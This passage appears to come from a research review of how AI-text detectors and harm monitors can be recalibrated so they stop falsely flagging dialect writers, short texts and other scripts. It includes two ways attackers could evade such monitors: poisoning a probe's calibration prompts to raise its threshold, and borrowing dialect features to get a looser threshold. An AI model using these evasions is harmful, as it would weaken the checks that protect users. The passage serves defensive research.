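3. Train on some passages in Latin script and some with look-alike letters.
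4. Shorten half of the human training passages to lengths typical of machine text.
5. Use separate thresholds for short texts.
6. Also flag text that a version of Binoculars considers machine-written, with both thresholds adjusted to keep the combined target at 1%.

Each row in the table includes all the repairs before it. The recall figures are for machine text by models in the training data.

| Repair | FPR | FPR, 50-word excerpts | Recall | Recall, 50-word excerpts | Recall, Latin script |
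|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | – |
| 1. Local threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| 2. Conversion to Cyrillic | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 99.0% |
| 3. Training on both scripts | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| 4. Matched lengths | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| 5. Thresholds by length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 99.2% |
| 6. Second detector | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 85.2% |

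The first two repairs, neither of which required retraining, were enough to bring the detector's FPR to about the same level as the final version's. With only those two, the detector also caught more text from familiar models than the final version did. The final version caught more text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan (57.6%, up from 47.1%), and its recall on that text was more stable. When Ozaman recalculated the thresholds from random redraws of the calibration and test passages, recall on KazLLM text ranged from 5% to 80% for the detector with only a local threshold and from 44% to 74% for the final version.

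The 0.9% FPR may be an underestimate, because Ozaman chose the final design after seeing test results. In a separate check on the calibration passages, which judged each passage by thresholds set on other topics, the FPR was 1.5% and recall was 89.0%. The calibration passages included no student writing, so a school would still need to test the detector on its own students' essays.

The script conversion was also easier than it would be in real use, because a program had produced the Latin-script text by fixed rules that another program could largely reverse. After conversion to Latin script and back, 96.1% of words were unchanged. Real people's informal Latin spellings would be harder to convert.

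As described earlier, a local threshold couldn't rescue the public detectors trained on English, because their scores ranked Kazakh texts poorly.

### Calibration with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed average FPR. It compares a new text's score with the scores of *m* harmless texts:

p = (1 + number of harmless texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

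The monitor flags the text if p is no higher than the target FPR. Suppose there are 199 harmless texts and four score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/200, or 2.5%, and a monitor with a 5% target flags the new text. Whatever the distribution of scores, a harmless new text from the same population as the others is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it will be in the top ten, and be flagged, 5% of the time.

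Janga and Zhan used this method to set a separate threshold for each of six text lengths. Over 300 random splits of the data, the FPR averaged between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length, though it usually varied by a percentage point or two between splits. The separate thresholds avoided the rise in Binoculars' false positives on short texts described earlier.

The guarantee applies only to the group as a whole. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human texts and 1.4% of the longest. Similarly, a guarantee for "dialect writers" could hold even if the false positive rate for one dialect were high.

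Even with correct thresholds, detectors miss many short machine texts. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to phishing detection, points out that the method doesn't improve the ranking of scores. Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector give no verdict at lengths where its recall is too low. If detectors had to catch at least half of machine texts, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would give verdicts. "Not enough text" is a useful answer when someone may be accused of cheating, but a monitor that guards against attacks still has to decide whether to let the request through.

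### Resetting a probe after a model update

When a model update shifts an activation probe's scores, the simplest fix is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 stored prompts on nine combinations of update and dataset. The average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

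In the worst case described earlier, the update raised recall from 40% to 79% along with the FPR, and the reset lowered recall to 35%. The updated probe caught more harm only because it flagged more of everything, so the reset removed that extra detection along with the false positives.

Using live traffic instead of trusted prompts is riskier. One method keeps the share of traffic that the probe flags the same as before the update. It worked when harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the probe could still flag only the same share of traffic. Another method re-estimates the average and spread of the activations. On live traffic, it gave false positive rates between about 5 and 24 times the target, and it was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cases.

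The stored prompts also have to be trustworthy. A 1% target allows ten flags among 1,000 prompts. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, they can use up all ten flags, which puts the new threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In the tests, this cut recall to below 2%. A few labelling mistakes could do similar damage, so anyone using this method for a dialect would need people who know the dialect to check the sample.

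Nobody in these studies reset a probe's threshold for a particular writing style. Shire and Kim cite another team's finding that resetting a threshold on harmless prompts restores the false positive rate only if those prompts come from the population for which the original threshold was validated. Resetting it on standard English prompts would therefore not guarantee the same rate on prompts written in dialect.

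### Rewriting text into a standard style

A service could also convert unusual text into standard language before scoring it. The best-tested example is conversion between alphabets, which worked well for Kazakh. Formatting can be cleaned up in a similar way. Ozaman removed invisible characters and made spaces, quotation marks and dashes uniform before running any detector. The same cleanup would have removed the non-breaking spaces that distorted the Czech comparison, but it would have raised the children's false positive rate.

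Rewriting dialect is harder, and no one seems to have tested directly whether it reduces a harm monitor's false positives. The back-translations that Kim and colleagues used to check their dialect prompts mostly preserved the content, which suggests the approach is feasible. A good next step would be to compare NSFW-T's verdicts on the back-translations with those on the dialect prompts.

Such a test should include harmful prompts, because a translator may soften a threat or leave out the threatening words. The translator may also refuse, as GPT-5.4 did with some harmful prompts when it wrote the dialect versions. A service could review refused prompts more closely, but that would create a new source of false positives.

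AI-text detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT polished them. But rewriting with a language model makes the text partly machine-written, which is what these detectors are meant to flag. Professional human editing isn't a dependable remedy either, since it raised some detectors' false positive rates and lowered others'.

Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the internal representation of dialect text so that it is closer to that of standard English, instead of rewriting the words. If several filters shared that representation, one correction could help them all, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

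### Passing text to a stronger reader

A small monitor can pass difficult cases to a larger model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a guard model with 147 million parameters that passes uncertain items to one with 8 billion. In a multilingual test, passing on 62% of prompts instead of 43% raised the F1 score for prompts by 3.7 points, and passing on 58% of replies instead of 35% raised the score for replies by 5.2 points. These are large shares of the traffic, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false positives. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) says that earlier systems of this kind rarely accounted for the harm caused by false positives or poorly calibrated confidence.

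A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to which unfamiliar texts need a second review, because monitors gave high scores to many of the harmless texts described earlier. A system that sent only uncertain cases for review would miss these mistakes. It could instead send text with unusual perplexity, but none of these studies tested whether that reduces false positives.

If the only aim is to remove false positives, the stronger model needs to reread only what the first monitor flagged. In the earlier example of a service with a million items a day, that would be about 2,040 items, compared with 50,000 if the stronger model reread everything in the unusual style. Rereading everything in that style would be worthwhile only if the first monitor also missed harmful text there.

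The second model also has to judge the kind of text in question better than the first. GPT-4.1 rated the toxicity of translated sentences much more consistently than a small model did, which suggests that a stronger second model may help with dialect. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged more security questions than the probe it would have been checking.

### Different thresholds for different groups

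The remedies differ in how much an operator must know about the writer:

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Needed for each new text |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Harmful and harmless text in each style, correctly labelled | Nothing |
| Local calibration | Harmless text from the people the monitor will serve | Nothing, if it serves only them |
| Thresholds by length or script | Harmless text of each length or in each script | The text itself |
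| Rewriting | A translator that preserves harmful and harmless content | Nothing, if it rewrites everything |
| Stronger reader | A model that handles the style well | Nothing, if it rereads every flag |
| Thresholds by dialect | Harmless text in each dialect | The writer's dialect, stated or inferred |

The argument for giving each group of writers its own threshold is that if harmless messages in a dialect score higher, a shared threshold falsely flags their writers more often. *READER* (2026) supports this indirectly, since most of the AI-text detectors it tested were more accurate with a separate threshold for each kind of text than with one for all of them. However, those thresholds were the best possible for the test data, and they differed by subject area, not by group of writer.

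Separate thresholds for each dialect work better the more reliably the monitor ranks harmful text above harmless text in that dialect. NSFW-T's published error rates allow a rough estimate, assuming the scores follow normal curves with equal spread. African American English mostly needs a different threshold, because with a higher one the filter could match its 15.6% FPR on standard English and still catch about 73% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% in standard English. Matching that FPR for Chicano English would cut recall from 76% to about 44%, so the filter needs a better classifier for that dialect.

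A service must also identify the dialect correctly. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes a system that combined a general toxicity classifier with a model that recognises African American English. In some of the system's errors, the general classifier had correctly judged a tweet to be toxic, but the dialect model had wrongly identified it as African American English. For many writers, inferring a dialect also means guessing their race, which they may not want a company to do.

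Attackers could also exploit the higher threshold. In the earlier normal-curve example, a monitor with a 1% FPR caught 75% of harmful text, and a dialect raised all scores by one standard deviation. Raising the dialect's threshold by the same amount would restore both rates for text written in it. But an attacker who used just enough of the dialect to get the higher threshold, without raising the message's score, would be caught only 37% of the time.

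Guarantees for many groups also require a lot of data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that running a separate conformal procedure for each group controls each group's risk, but not the chance that at least one guarantee fails. If each of 20 independent thresholds has a 5% chance of missing its target, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A standard correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% FPR from 299 to 597 harmless texts per group, or almost 12,000 in total. The paper proposes using the hierarchy among groups, which could suit dialects because data on one dialect might be informative about related ones.

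Using smaller groups can't solve the problem completely. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, without strong assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to give an exact guarantee for every individual input. A writer whose style is unusual even within their dialect could still be flagged repeatedly, even if the dialect as a whole met its target. That writer would need a way to appeal, whatever threshold the service used.
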